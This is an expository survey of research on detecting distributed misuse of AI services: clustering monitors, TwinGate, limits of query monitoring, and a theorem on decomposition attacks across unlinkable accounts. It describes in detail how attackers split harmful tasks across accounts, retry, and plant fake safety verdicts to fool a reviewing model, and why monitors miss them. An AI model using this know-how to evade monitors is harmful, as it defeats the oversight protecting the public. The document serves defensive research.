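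Checking a user's credentials doesn't establish their intent either. In May 2026, Anthropic discovered a researcher outside the United States using Claude to plan experiments on bird flu, including genetic changes associated with airborne spread between mammals. The researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Verification might have confirmed everything the researcher said about the job, but Anthropic would still have had to decide whether to support the experiments.

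Restricted access also attracts thieves. The actor who stockpiled verified accounts attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt to reach the model failed, but the actor stole working API keys from one AI vendor. If a thief took over an approved account, the thief's requests would appear under the verified user's name. Anthropic therefore wants trusted access to include enough data retention to show what approved users go on to do.

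## Detecting coordinated activity across accounts

A provider that can't tell who is behind each account can still look for evidence that accounts are being used together. Some of this evidence is metadata, meaning facts about a request other than its content, such as the payment method, network address and time. The rest is in the content, because accounts used for the same project may send similar requests.

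### Shared cards and shared prompts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic in identical patterns, which Anthropic took as a sign that someone was spreading one workload over many accounts. Anthropic used request metadata to trace accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and it matched metadata from Moonshot's campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. Timing also helped, as MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

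The prompts also revealed the campaigns. An instruction to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless in one account, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability, do not look like ordinary use.

Campaigns of this size leave a lot of evidence. Someone who splits one harmful task across ten accounts leaves much less, and the ten requests may share neither a payment card nor any wording. Some parts of the task may not reach the provider at all, because attackers may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI labs and cloud providers, which helps with known campaigns.

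### How the clustering monitor works

Brown and colleagues built their 2026 monitor to catch the distributed agent attack, in which an orchestrator hands disguised subtasks to agents under separate accounts. It works from the content of the agents' conversations and needs no payment or network data. Its main tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Each new request goes through up to five steps:

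1. A standard monitor, which reads only the current conversation, gives the request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model converts the agent's current context into an embedding.
3. The system compares this embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of earlier contexts. It adds the request to the nearest cluster, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
4. The cluster stores its suspicious contexts in a buffer, without duplicates and with the most suspicious first.
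5. In rare cases, a language model reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier contexts in the cluster, and decides whether to allow it.

The third step assigns each new request to a cluster. Let *e* be the embedding of the request and *c*ⱼ the centre of existing cluster *j*. The system finds the cluster *j* with the largest dot product *e* · *c*ⱼ. (A dot product multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the results.) If that value is below a threshold τ, the request becomes the centre of a new cluster. Otherwise it joins cluster *j*, whose centre shifts slightly toward it. With τ = 0.7, a request that scores 0.82 against one cluster and 0.40 against another would join the first.

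A request reaches the fifth step if it looks quite suspicious by itself, though not enough for an outright refusal, or if its cluster has collected enough evidence from other sessions. For the cluster to qualify, several earlier contexts must score above a minimum, and the top few scores must have a high enough total. Suppose the standard monitor refuses anything that scores above 0.8, and a cluster holds contexts from three accounts with scores of 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6. The monitor would not refuse any of them alone, but together they could trigger a review. The reviewing model is instructed to treat similar steps in different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one.

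Clustering avoids most of the work of comparing conversations. With 100,000 stored transcripts there are about five billion pairs, so regrouping everything whenever a request arrived would be impractical. Comparing only the new request with every transcript would still take 100,000 comparisons. If the transcripts form 1,000 clusters, the routing rule needs 1,000. In the notation of Brown and colleagues, *d* is the length of an embedding, *N* the number of transcripts and *M* the number of clusters. Full regrouping takes on the order of *dN*² operations and routing takes on the order of *dM*, plus a small amount for sorting the results. The language model, which needs more computation, runs only on the few requests that reach it. Periodic regrouping, which Anthropic's usage-analysis tool Clio relies on, takes less computation than regrouping at every request but is too slow to stop an attack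 in progress.

The method assumes that disguised subtasks still resemble each other. This is plausible for hacking, because the agents all work on the same target. In two of the paper's three sample attacks, nearly every subagent examined the same file. The sub-questions of a biology problem may have no such common object, and the paper tests the method only on cyberattacks.

### How much it caught

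For the main test, Brown and colleagues hid distributed attacks in recorded traffic from coding agents and web assistants, with either 10 or 100 benign conversations for every harmful one. They repeated the test five times with fresh background traffic. The standard monitor and the clustering monitor both used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. As before, a campaign counted as caught if at least one of its harmful requests was refused. The false positive rate is the share of benign conversations with at least one refusal.

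| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard, at its best | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, looser setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering, looser setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The strongest evidence for the clustering monitor is in the bottom two rows, where it matched the standard monitor's recall with fewer than half as many wrongful refusals. At the stricter setting, it caught about one more campaign in every ten than the standard monitor did.

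According to the paper's abstract, the advantage narrows as the benign background grows very large. The figures above don't show this clearly because they come from different false positive rates, but it would make sense. Extra traffic can fill the attack's clusters in a clustering monitor with other people's requests, while it doesn't change what a standard monitor reads in any one conversation. Real traffic probably has far more than 100 benign conversations for each one that belongs to a distributed attack, so the 100 to 1 ratio is still an easy test.

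The clustering monitor also detected attacks sooner. On a measure meant to capture the slowest detections, attackers took 25.4 harmful steps before it caught them, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor. This measure counts a missed campaign at its full length, and at these settings the standard monitor missed 32% of campaigns and the clustering monitor 15%. Part of the improvement therefore comes from missing fewer attacks rather than catching the same ones earlier. An agent that has already broken in can also do a lot in 25 steps.

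The clustering monitor added almost no delay for about 99% of the traffic, since scoring and routing are quick. The rest had to wait for the language model to read across accounts. This matters because a provider is unlikely to adopt a safeguard that makes every customer wait.

GPT-4.1 mini dates from April 2025, and both results might improve with a newer judge. The latest single-session monitor may not be the best choice, because in a distributed attack the first step of the clustering monitor receives inputs closer to isolated requests. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* works well on long agent sessions, but language-model classifiers did better on isolated requests at low false positive rates.

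### What a 1.47% false positive rate means

A monitor with a false positive rate of 1.47% would wrongly flag 14,700 of one million benign conversations. If the same traffic also contained ten distributed campaigns, a monitor with 65.8% recall would catch six or seven of them. About one flag in 2,200 would be correct if each caught campaign produced one flag, and fewer than one in 200 if each produced ten.

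The looser setting would catch eight or nine of the ten campaigns but produce 43,000 wrongful flags. Compared with the stricter setting, that is about two more campaigns caught and 28,300 more wrongful flags. Whether the tradeoff is justified depends on what the campaigns could do and what happens to the people flagged.

Having people review every flag would be slow and expensive. At five minutes each, 14,700 flags would take one person 1,225 hours, or about 31 working weeks. A service with hundreds of millions of users could handle a million conversations in a small part of a day. Each review may also take longer than five minutes, because the reviewer has to read contexts from several accounts and decide whether they belong to one plan. A fast agent might finish the attack before anyone reviewed the flag. Human review therefore makes sense only for a small selection, such as clusters with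 many suspicious accounts or signs of a particularly dangerous target.

Automatic refusal is fast enough, and it is how the monitor worked in the test. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would wrongly refuse a request in one of every 68 benign conversations. A user with 50 benign conversations would have about a 52% chance of at least one wrongful refusal if the errors were independent. Many people could tolerate that, but automatic suspension at the same rate would be indefensible because it would remove a large share of a service's regular users within a few months.

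The provider could require more evidence before it acts against an account. If another check wrongly confirmed only 1% of the 14,700 flags, 147 innocent conversations would remain flagged. But the model that reads across accounts is already a second check, and another model reading the same transcripts would probably repeat some of its mistakes. Evidence of a shared payment card or device would be more useful, because it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the text.

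Unlike errors within one account, errors across accounts can also cause an innocent user to be refused partly because of what strangers wrote. People whose legitimate work resembles an attack are most at risk. Brown and colleagues built their test attacks from security training exercises, and thirty students doing the same exercise from thirty accounts would form the kind of cluster the monitor is designed to detect. The benign traffic in the test consisted of general coding and web tasks, so the 1.47% figure doesn't measure how often such a class would be flagged.

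### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Brown and colleagues also ran a red-team exercise, in which people attack a safeguard to find its weaknesses. Over two months, six members of the team made more than 100,000 attacks across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user IDs. They tried to get the guarded model to complete hacking exercises that GPT-5.2 could solve but weaker models generally couldn't. They had much more information than a real attacker would, since a dashboard showed them each request's suspicion score and cluster. They could also clear the monitor's stored state and start again.

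The exercise exposed two faults in the design. First, changes in vocabulary could cause the embedding model to scatter one attack across several neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. The final version matches each request to a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest one. Second, ambiguous examples stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false positives. Removing duplicates and showing the reviewing model only the most suspicious contexts reduced this problem.

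The clustering monitor also helped to catch ordinary jailbreaks, although the team hadn't designed it for them. People rarely find a working jailbreak on the first attempt, so they revise it and try again, often from a new account. A standard monitor evaluates each version separately, while the clustering monitor can compare them. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions. Extra text within a conversation helped only up to a few thousand tokens.

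This advantage depends on the attacker practising where the monitor can observe the attempts. Someone who perfects a jailbreak on another company's model, or on a model running at home, could submit only the finished version, leaving no failed attempts to compare it with.

Some attackers targeted the reviewing model by planting false approvals and fake safety verdicts in the text it would read. The monitor caught 528 of these 644 sessions (82%), and all 29 sessions in which someone split a task within one conversation. The red-teamers worked on successive versions of the monitor, so these rates may not describe the final one. Missing 18% of poisoning sessions is a large gap for a safeguard that relies on a model reading text written by attackers. Brown and colleagues say that the monitor does not solve distributed misuse. An attacker with a careful disguise or a strong jailbreak can still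 hide evidence and complete part of a task.

### TwinGate's search for a shared goal

The clustering monitor uses a general-purpose embedding model and needs a language model to recognize a common purpose. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, instead trained an embedding model to place the pieces of one harmful goal close together, even if they share no words. They assumed the worst case for linkage, in which requests from many users arrive in a stream with no trustworthy account, session or network information.

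Ordinary embeddings often fail to link requests that serve the same harmful goal, because they group texts by topic. A request for a script that goes through folders has little in common with a request for an encryption routine, although ransomware needs both. To connect such requests, the researchers trained the model on thousands of harmful goals split into pieces. They also included each whole goal, so that the embeddings of its pieces would move towards the goal's embedding even if the pieces had little in common.

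The training method is called asymmetric contrastive learning. For each harmful piece *i*, the model tries to reduce this loss:

loss(*i*) = − average over *p* of log [ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ₚ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ / τ) ]

Here *z* is a text's embedding, *p* runs over the other texts from the same harmful goal, *j* runs over every other text in the training batch, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss responds to differences. The loss falls when text *i* moves closer to the other texts from its goal and away from everything else. The method is asymmetric because harmless requests appear only in the sum over *j*, so they push texts from harmful goals away but never attract each other. Performance collapsed when the researchers treated harmless requests the same way as harmful ones.

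In use, TwinGate has two embedding models, and every request goes through two tests:

- The first model, which has had no special training, looks for an earlier request with almost the same meaning. If there is one, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision.
- If there isn't, the specially trained model looks for an earlier request that seems to serve the same harmful goal. TwinGate blocks the new request if it finds a close enough match, and allows it otherwise.

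The first piece of an attack always gets through, because there is nothing to match it against. On a subset of the test data, the first block came at request 2.65 on average, after the attacker had collected one or two answers. Requiring two matches instead of one lowered recall from 77% to 73% and delayed the average first block to request 3.40.

In the main test, TwinGate caught more than 76% of harmful goals and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of benign requests. These figures don't allow a fair comparison with the clustering monitor, whose 1.47% false positive rate is per conversation, not per request. At 0.2% per request, a conversation with ten requests would have about a 2% chance of a wrongful block if the errors were independent. The two systems were also tested on different attacks, and a goal counted as caught if TwinGate blocked any of its pieces.

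TwinGate remained effective against attackers who adapted to it. An automated decomposition attack that succeeded 99% of the time without a defence succeeded about 9% of the time against TwinGate. The success rate rose to 16% when the attacker rephrased every piece, and to 18% with a method that used the exact weights of TwinGate's trained model. As in the red-team exercise, the attacker's failed attempts helped the defence, because TwinGate stored them and could match later pieces against them.

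The main doubts are about how TwinGate would handle traffic unlike its test data. Sun and colleagues removed duplicates from their dataset, but real users constantly ask the same questions. If TwinGate has already allowed a common question, it will also allow it for an attacker who needs the answer. A mistaken block would also apply to everyone who asked that question later. The harmful goals in the training and test sets came from the same four public safety benchmarks, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of harm.

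Memory is also limited. One 40-gigabyte graphics processor could hold about six million past requests before it slowed down sharply. At the test's rate of 1,000 requests per second, that covers only 100 minutes of traffic, and an attacker could wait longer. Merging similar entries would extend the period to nearly seven hours, since performance held up when the database had room for only a quarter of the requests. Performance fell badly when it had room for only a tenth. A large provider could also add more hardware.

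TwinGate doesn't need a language model to read past conversations, and it could process more than 1,700 requests a second on four processors. But it decides whether to block a request based only on similarity, so a reviewer who wanted to know why it blocked one would find another request with a similar embedding and no explanation of how the two were related. The clustering monitor, by contrast, gives the reviewer a set of suspicious transcripts to read.

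The task is easier for both systems when harmless users and attackers ask for different things. Sun and colleagues, a team with the same lead author, tested adapted versions of both on harmless users who needed the same pieces as the attackers. Neither version stopped any attacks within the allowed rate of wrongful refusals.

### When ordinary users also move together

Coordination is not suspicious in itself. Hundreds of students may ask about the same problem before a homework deadline, and a company's software may send one template from several accounts. Khilar (2026) argues in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* that a monitor can identify a campaign only when its accounts look more alike than those of any group of ordinary users active in the same week.

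Khilar tested this on public logs of real ChatGPT conversations, treating each network address as an account. Khilar simulated a distillation campaign across fifty of the accounts in a week's traffic, with each sending about as many queries as a typical user. Detectors looked for a group of accounts whose queries, taken together, were unusual compared with those of groups in earlier weeks. On 17 weeks of data not used in the design, three such detectors caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that assessed each account separately had caught almost nothing in the earlier data.

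The campaigns became harder to find when half of each account's queries were ordinary. Only one of the three detectors still worked, and it caught the campaigns in 50% to 96% of weeks, depending on the set-up. It checks whether the accounts depart from normal use in the same direction, regardless of how far each one departs. Adding ordinary queries makes an account's departure smaller but doesn't change its direction.

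The same detector raised an alarm every week when ten harmless accounts ran a standard mathematics test on the model. The accounts were in fact coordinated, but their content did not distinguish a customer evaluating the model from a competitor copying it. Detection also fell from 98% to 32% when a campaign started small and grew during the weeks used to set the detector's baseline.

Campaign accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts in each test, a far larger share than a big provider would face. In other tests, where the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector both sensitive and reliable enough to use. Analyzing content alone is therefore a poor way to find a small group on a large service.

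Comparing accounts' queries works much better once the provider has found part of the group by other means. Given 30% of the accounts in a campaign, Khilar could use the similarity of their queries to recover 96% to 100% of the whole group. The test favored the method, which was given the size of the campaign and used thresholds fitted to the test data. The test also involved distillation, in which all the accounts ask about similar things, whereas the pieces of a task divided among accounts may be less alike.

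Still, the result suggests that a provider can first find accounts through a shared payment card or a banned proxy, then use the content of their requests to find others that used a different card. Because the search starts from a group already under suspicion instead of a million mostly innocent conversations, the base rate of misuse is much higher. Khilar nevertheless recommends that a person review the results before the provider acts, because a legitimate testing team can appear in them.

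## What happens when accounts cannot be linked

Matching accounts by their queries worked well for Khilar once the provider knew part of the group. A careful attacker might leave no such starting point. They could send each piece of the task from an account that shares no payment card, device or network address with the others, then combine the answers on a private computer. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun and colleagues work out how well any monitor could do in that situation, even one with unlimited computing power and a perfect understanding of every request.

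### Two identical logs

The argument depends on the difference between linkable groups and access coalitions. A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can connect through an account, timing or other metadata. An access coalition is a person or team that pools all the answers it receives. One coalition may be behind twenty linkable groups, and a reseller relay that looks like one customer may serve a dozen coalitions. Monitors add up requests by linkable group because that is what they can observe, but a harmful task is complete only when one coalition has all the pieces.

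Suppose a task needs three pieces, A, B and C. The provider's log contains the first four columns of this table. The last two columns describe two situations that could have produced the log.

| Time | Linkable group | Request | Decision | Who has the answer, case 1 | Who has the answer, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 1 | Piece A | Allow | The attacker | A student |
| 9:20 | 2 | Piece B | Allow | The attacker | A programmer |
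| 9:45 | 3 | Piece C | Allow | The attacker | A security trainer |

The attacker in case 1 is the only person who completes the task. A monitor gets the same input at 9:00 in both cases, so it makes the same decision. The logs therefore still match at 9:20, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. (If the monitor makes random choices, assume it uses the same random numbers in both cases.) Blocking piece C would stop an attack in case 1 but turn away an innocent trainer in case 2, and the provider could not find out afterwards which it had done.

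More analysis of the log doesn't help, because embeddings, risk scores, summaries and even a draft of the model's answer are all computed from the same requests. They are the same whether one person sent those requests or several people did. A better model might recognize that A, B and C are parts of one attack, but it still couldn't tell whether one person has all three answers.

This proves that both cases are possible, but not that they are equally likely. If three new accounts asked for three rare, complementary pieces within an hour, most investigators would suspect a single person. How often they would be right depends on how many other people ask for the same pieces. That number also determines how many legitimate users a provider must turn away to stop an attack.

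### The limit for a single attempt

If an attacker gets one try at each piece, and nothing in the log distinguishes the attacker's request from legitimate requests for the same piece, each request is equally likely to be the attacker's. If ten legitimate users ask for piece A, the provider must block all eleven requests, including the ten legitimate ones, to be certain of blocking the attacker's. To have a 50% chance, it must block five legitimate requests on average.

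An attacker who lacks one piece can't finish, so the provider only has to block one piece per task. The cheapest choice is the piece with the fewest legitimate requests. Add up those smallest numbers over all the tasks and the total is *D*, the number of legitimate requests that the provider must block to stop every task. If *B* is the number it blocks on average, then

minimum attack success = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

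Attack success here means the success rate on the task the monitor protects least. A provider could reach this limit exactly with one secret, weighted coin toss. With probability *B*/*D* it would block every request for the chosen piece of every task, and otherwise it would block nothing. No provider would run a service this way, but the scheme proves that the formula gives the lowest attack success any monitor could achieve under the same assumptions.

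Sun and colleagues applied the formula to 91 tasks made up of 365 pieces. They had 11,393 legitimate requests for the same pieces (matched requests), with between 10 and 53 per piece. Adding up the smallest count from each task gives *D* = 1,998, or about 22 per task.

| Goal | Matched requests blocked | Share of 11,393 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the cheapest quarter of the tasks | about 254 | 2.23% |
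| Stop the cheapest half of the tasks | 656 | 5.76% |
| Halve attack success on every task | 999 | 8.77% |
| Stop every task | 1,998 | 17.54% |

A provider can stop half the tasks more easily than it can halve the success rate on every task, because it can leave the tasks that are hardest to stop unprotected. This is reasonable if the tasks are equally dangerous, but an attacker who wants an unprotected one will always succeed.

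A provider that will block at most 1% of matched requests can block about 114 of them. Attack success on the least protected task is then at least 94.3% by the formula. More traffic doesn't change this bound if every piece becomes equally more popular, because *D* grows in proportion.

These percentages refer to matched requests, which may be a tiny part of a provider's traffic. If matched requests made up 0.061% of harmless requests, as in one of the paper's simulations, a monitor that recognized every piece perfectly could stop all the attacks while refusing only 0.0155% of harmless requests, or about one in 6,450. Sun and colleagues object that this average makes the monitor seem less disruptive than it is, because adding unrelated requests to the calculation lowers the figure without changing which attacks succeed. The harmless requests refused also all come from people who need the same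 pieces as an attacker. The theorem doesn't determine whether the protection justifies these refusals. A provider may still decide that some capabilities are dangerous enough to turn those people away or send them to a trusted-access program.

### Regular customers make defence cheaper

The formula assumes that attackers and legitimate users all arrive through new accounts, but many legitimate users are returning customers. If a software company has asked for piece A every week for a year, the provider can recognize its account and has reason to treat it differently from a new one.

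One simple rule is for the monitor to choose one piece of each task, refuse the first request for it from any linkable group it hasn't seen before, and accept later ones. A regular customer is refused once and then served normally, while an attacker with a new account and only one try gets nothing. When all the legitimate requests for a piece came from one stable group, this rule stopped every attack and blocked about 0.80% of matched requests, or one for each of the 91 tasks. When every legitimate user also arrived through a new group, stopping every attack again meant blocking 17.54% of matched requests.

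Real traffic would fall somewhere between these extremes, so Sun and colleagues tried many other ways of grouping the legitimate requests. In one set of simulations with random groupings, they let a rule of this kind refuse 1% of matched requests. The median attack success was 80%, and most results lay between 36% and 91%. A provider would have to study its own customers to know where in that range it stood. New customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong, would also receive nearly all the refusals.

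### Retries remove the advantage

The rule for new accounts fails if a blocked attacker can try again. The provider then has to block every attempt at a piece, which also blocks every attempt by a legitimate user who looks the same. Each extra attempt therefore uses up more of the refusals the provider can tolerate.

Let *R* be the number of attempts allowed per piece, β the share of legitimate requests that the provider refuses, including retries, and *d* the share it would have to refuse to stop every task in one attempt. The limit becomes

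minimum attack success = max(0, 1 − β / (*d* × [*R* − (*R* − 1)β]))

With one attempt, this reduces to the earlier formula. With stable customer groups, *d* is about 0.80%, so a provider willing to refuse 1% can bring attack success to zero. With two attempts per piece, the same 1% leaves attack success at 37%, and with sixteen, at 92%.

The severity of this problem depends partly on how the provider counts harm to legitimate users. A person whose request fails sixteen times adds sixteen refusals to β but is one person without an answer. If the provider limits the share of people who never get an answer instead of the share of refused requests, the number of attempts no longer appears in the formula. In both cases, the best policy is to refuse consistently. A monitor that decides afresh each time is easier to get past by retrying. If it lets 10% of attempts through at random, an attacker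 with 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of getting the piece.

Attackers also learn from retries what gets through, but the provider doesn't learn whether it has blocked an attacker or a customer. In simulations with one attempt per piece, attackers who could first learn from allow and block decisions had a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for attackers who always behaved the same way.

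### Ten policies on trial

Sun and colleagues then tested monitors that could actually run on a service, along with two points of comparison, a policy with no defence and one with inside information. They started from synthetic cybersecurity programming tasks, which they ran only in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can't affect real systems. Each task had to meet four conditions:

- Commercial models refused the task when asked for it whole.
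- The attacker's own model, a version of Qwen3.5-35B with its refusals removed, couldn't do the task alone.
- The protected service answered a request for each piece.
- The assembled answers passed automatic tests of the whole task.

Of 491 tasks screened, 262 met the conditions, and 91 of those had at least ten legitimate requests for every piece. Language models wrote the legitimate requests by putting each piece into an innocent setting, and a request counted only if its answer passed the same tests as the attacker's. The rest of the traffic came mostly from logs of real chatbot conversations.

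A policy was acceptable if it refused no more than 1% of the matched requests and no more than 0.5% of other traffic. The researchers set each monitor's thresholds on one group of task families and tested it on others. The table covers 11 families that were not used to train or tune the monitors, with one attempt per piece.

| Policy | Attack success | Matched requests refused | Within both caps? |
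|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Classifier based on words and letter patterns | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Granite Guardian, a safety classifier | 99.0% | 0.3% | Yes |
| TwinGate, adapted | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Clustering monitor, adapted | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Model that reads a running summary | 2.5% | 64.7% | No |
| Model that compares requests with known harmful tasks | 48.6% | 19.0% | No |
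| Model that reads a neutral list of capabilities | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Matching of requests to known pieces | 83.5% | 4.6% | No |
| Perfect recognition of every piece | 0% | 25.5% | No |

Every policy within the caps let at least 99% of attacks succeed. In another test, with many legitimate requests for each piece, all such policies let every attack succeed when attackers had two attempts. Poor tuning explains only a little of the failure. Even when the researchers chose new thresholds using the 11 families, the best monitor still allowed 96.3% of attacks at 1% denial, and no monitor stopped every attack without refusing about 65% of the matched requests.

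The success rate on the first attempt depended heavily on how many legitimate users wanted the same pieces. With about 11.6 matched legitimate requests per attack request, the rate was at least 99.4% under every policy within the caps. With one matched request per attack request, it was 40% under the running-summary monitor and 65% under the capability-list monitor, but five attempts raised these rates to 84% and 100%. Monitoring should therefore work better for capabilities that few people have an innocent reason to want.

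The last row of the table is the best evidence that poor recognition isn't the main problem. The policy in that row used the researchers' own list of which request supplied which piece, but it still had to refuse a quarter of the matched requests because it pooled everyone's answers and treated them as one person's. When it kept a separate record for each linkable group instead, it refused no requests and so stopped no attacks. A hypothetical monitor with information about who was pooling answers could have stopped every attack, with no wrongful refusals, by blocking only the last piece.

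### How far to trust the test

The results for the language-model monitors are weaker evidence than they look. All four monitors used a small model with two billion parameters and read only the first 400 characters of each request. Every matched request began with a background passage, typically about 1,900 characters long, that opened with the same words. As a result, the monitors didn't read the part that asked for something in 2,488 of the 2,491 matched requests in the main test. Sun and colleagues found the problem and rescored the requests without the passage. The new scores still separated the pieces from unrelated traffic, but they distinguished attackers' requests from legitimate ones only about as well as chance. A strong model that read whole requests might choose better thresholds, but the experiment didn't include one.

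The design also builds in the theory's main assumption, that an attacker's requests look like ordinary customers' requests. The researchers rotated which of the interchangeable requests counted as the attacker's and left the log unchanged, so that a monitor couldn't identify the attacker by a quirk of wording. This makes the comparison fair, but it means the test can't show whether the assumption holds for real attackers. Someone planning a break-in might ask in a different order, at a different pace or with details that no customer would include.

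The results also don't measure how common such attacks are. Public data doesn't record who combines answers outside a service, and the researchers present their groupings as test conditions, not estimates. A success rate of 100% also refers only to tasks that an attacker can complete in pieces when nobody interferes, which were 53% of the tasks screened. All the tasks involved programming, where software can check whether the pieces fit together. Tasks in biology or fraud might be easier or harder to divide.

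The formula also favours the attacker by assuming that each piece belongs to only one task. If several tasks need the same piece, one refusal can stop them all. When the researchers made 80% of the pieces shared, the share of matched requests that had to be refused to stop every task fell from 17.5% to 13.4%, so the limit eased but didn't disappear.

### Why other monitors succeed

Several monitors have done well against divided tasks without contradicting the theorem. In some tests, the monitor could read everything the attacker collected. Pramod and colleagues kept each attack within one conversation, and their monitors were good at telling these conversations from harmless ones. *One Turn Too Late* describes a monitor for a single dialogue that looks for the earliest answer that would give the user enough to cause harm. In both cases, the linkable group and the access coalition are the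 same, and the theorem places no limit on a monitor that has this information.

The clustering monitor of Brown and colleagues does work across accounts. It beat a standard monitor because the attackers' requests resembled one another more than they resembled the general coding and web traffic around them. In the ten-policy test, by contrast, an adapted version faced legitimate users who wanted the same pieces as the attacker. TwinGate's good results, like those of the original clustering monitor, came from data without such users. The ten-policy test was also stricter, because a monitor had to keep the attacker from ever obtaining a necessary piece, and refusing one harmful request along the way was not enough.

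The two lines of research disagree more seriously about retries. Failed attempts helped the clustering monitor, but in the theorem they help only the attacker, because the theorem assumes that legitimate users who are refused retry exactly as attackers do. Real customers may give up, complain to support or ask a colleague. If they do, persistence after a refusal is a sign of misuse, and the limit for repeated attempts is too pessimistic. Nobody has measured how legitimate users respond to refusals on a real service.

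Khilar reaches a similar limit by a different argument, for campaigns that copy a model. Suppose that in a share π of weeks, some harmless group of accounts behaves exactly as the campaign would. Any monitor that catches the campaign would also flag that group. So if the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, its detection rate for the campaign is at most α/π. With false alarms in 1% of weeks and a harmless lookalike in 20%, the detection rate is at most 5%.

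Khilar's monitors still caught most simple campaigns, because the harmless groups in real chat logs didn't look enough like them. Khilar also shows that a small difference delays detection instead of preventing it. If *g* measures how strongly one week's evidence distinguishes a campaign from normal traffic, the best test needs about ln(1/α)/*g* weeks on average. With α at 1% and *g* at 0.5, that is roughly nine weeks. A test this slow would help against a campaign that runs for months, but much less against someone who needs four answers in one afternoon.

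### What gets around the limit

The theorems apply to a provider that has only its log and must decide on each request immediately. They no longer apply if the provider gets information from elsewhere or limits what people can do with the answers.

A provider that can link an attacker's accounts can add up their requests as if they came from one account. Identity checks can supply such links, with the weaknesses described earlier, and writing style might supply others. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) used language models to match pseudonymous profiles by their writing, for example by connecting accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles. Fewer accounts may therefore remain unlinkable over time. But the method relies on people's own posts, and requests written by software may contain little of their owner's style. Using the method this way would also strip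 anonymity from many people who have done nothing wrong.

**Costly identities.** Requiring money or effort for each new account makes it harder to retry from a new one, but attackers often pay less than the provider thinks. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, analyse resources that can support several accounts at once. If a phone number costs *K*, supports *m* accounts, and each account costs a further *c*, the price per account is *K*/*m* + *c* instead of *K* + *c*. For a one-dollar number that verifies five accounts, with five cents of other costs per account, each account costs 25 cents instead of $1.05. At published prices for phone verification, the usual per-account estimate was 1.6 to 4.3 times too high.

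Maleki and colleagues suggest limiting how many accounts one resource can support. A strict enough limit makes attackers pay full price again and costs an honest person with one account nothing extra, whereas raising the price of the resource affects everyone. Even the full price may not deter a small attack. In the ten-policy test, when the monitor blocked nothing, attacks on the unfamiliar tasks needed only about 3.5 accounts on average, or about $35 at $10 per account. Account prices are more likely to stop an attacker who needs hundreds of retries or a campaign with thousands of accounts.

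**Restricted tools.** When an AI agent acts inside a company's systems, the company can check whether each action is allowed, whatever the request looks like. *AGATE* (2026) describes a defence that links each action to its authorization and to the origin of the data it carries. The defence also records the effects of earlier actions, so it can connect steps that look harmless separately. In tests on 153 recorded attack chains, it had trouble when the agent rewrote parameters or reused content for legitimate reasons. This kind of defence protects only the systems it runs on, so it can't stop someone from taking code the assistant wrote and running it elsewhere.

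A provider can also make outputs from different accounts harder to combine. It could run a program in its own sandbox and return the result instead of the code, or withhold a sensitive answer until someone has verified its purpose. Checking a draft answer before release is less effective, because the draft comes from the same log and doesn't show who will combine it with other outputs. The check can still lead the provider to remove the most useful details. Honest users would lose those details too, and a programmer who asked for working code would have little use for a service that returned only the code's output.

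## How retention limits and privacy law restrict monitoring

The theorem about unlinkable accounts assumes that the provider has a complete log of past requests, but real providers often lack one. Users delete conversations, providers erase them on a schedule, and some business customers have contracts under which the provider stores nothing. These practices protect privacy but also remove evidence that a stateful monitor needs.

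### How long a monitor needs its records

| Method | Records it needs | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a single session | The current conversation | Until the session ends |
| Counting an account's flags | A score for each session, tied to the account | Weeks or months |
| Keeping a buffer of suspicious fragments | The text of the fragments | As long as a harmful project might last |
| Keeping an inventory of components | A short vector for each session | As long as a harmful project might last |
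| Clustering across accounts | Embeddings and suspicious transcripts from many accounts | At least as long as an attack lasts |
| Recognizing a banned user who returns | Payment, device and network details of the banned account | As long as the ban lasts |
| Investigating a flag | Full transcripts | Until the investigation ends |

Suppose an attack has five components and a monitor like Magnet flags anyone who has obtained four. An attacker who asks for one component every 11 days will finish 44 days after the first request. If the provider keeps transcripts for 30 days and rebuilds its inventory of components from them, it will never have more than three on record. If it kept transcripts for 55 days, it would have four on record 33 days after the first request and could flag the attacker before the last one.

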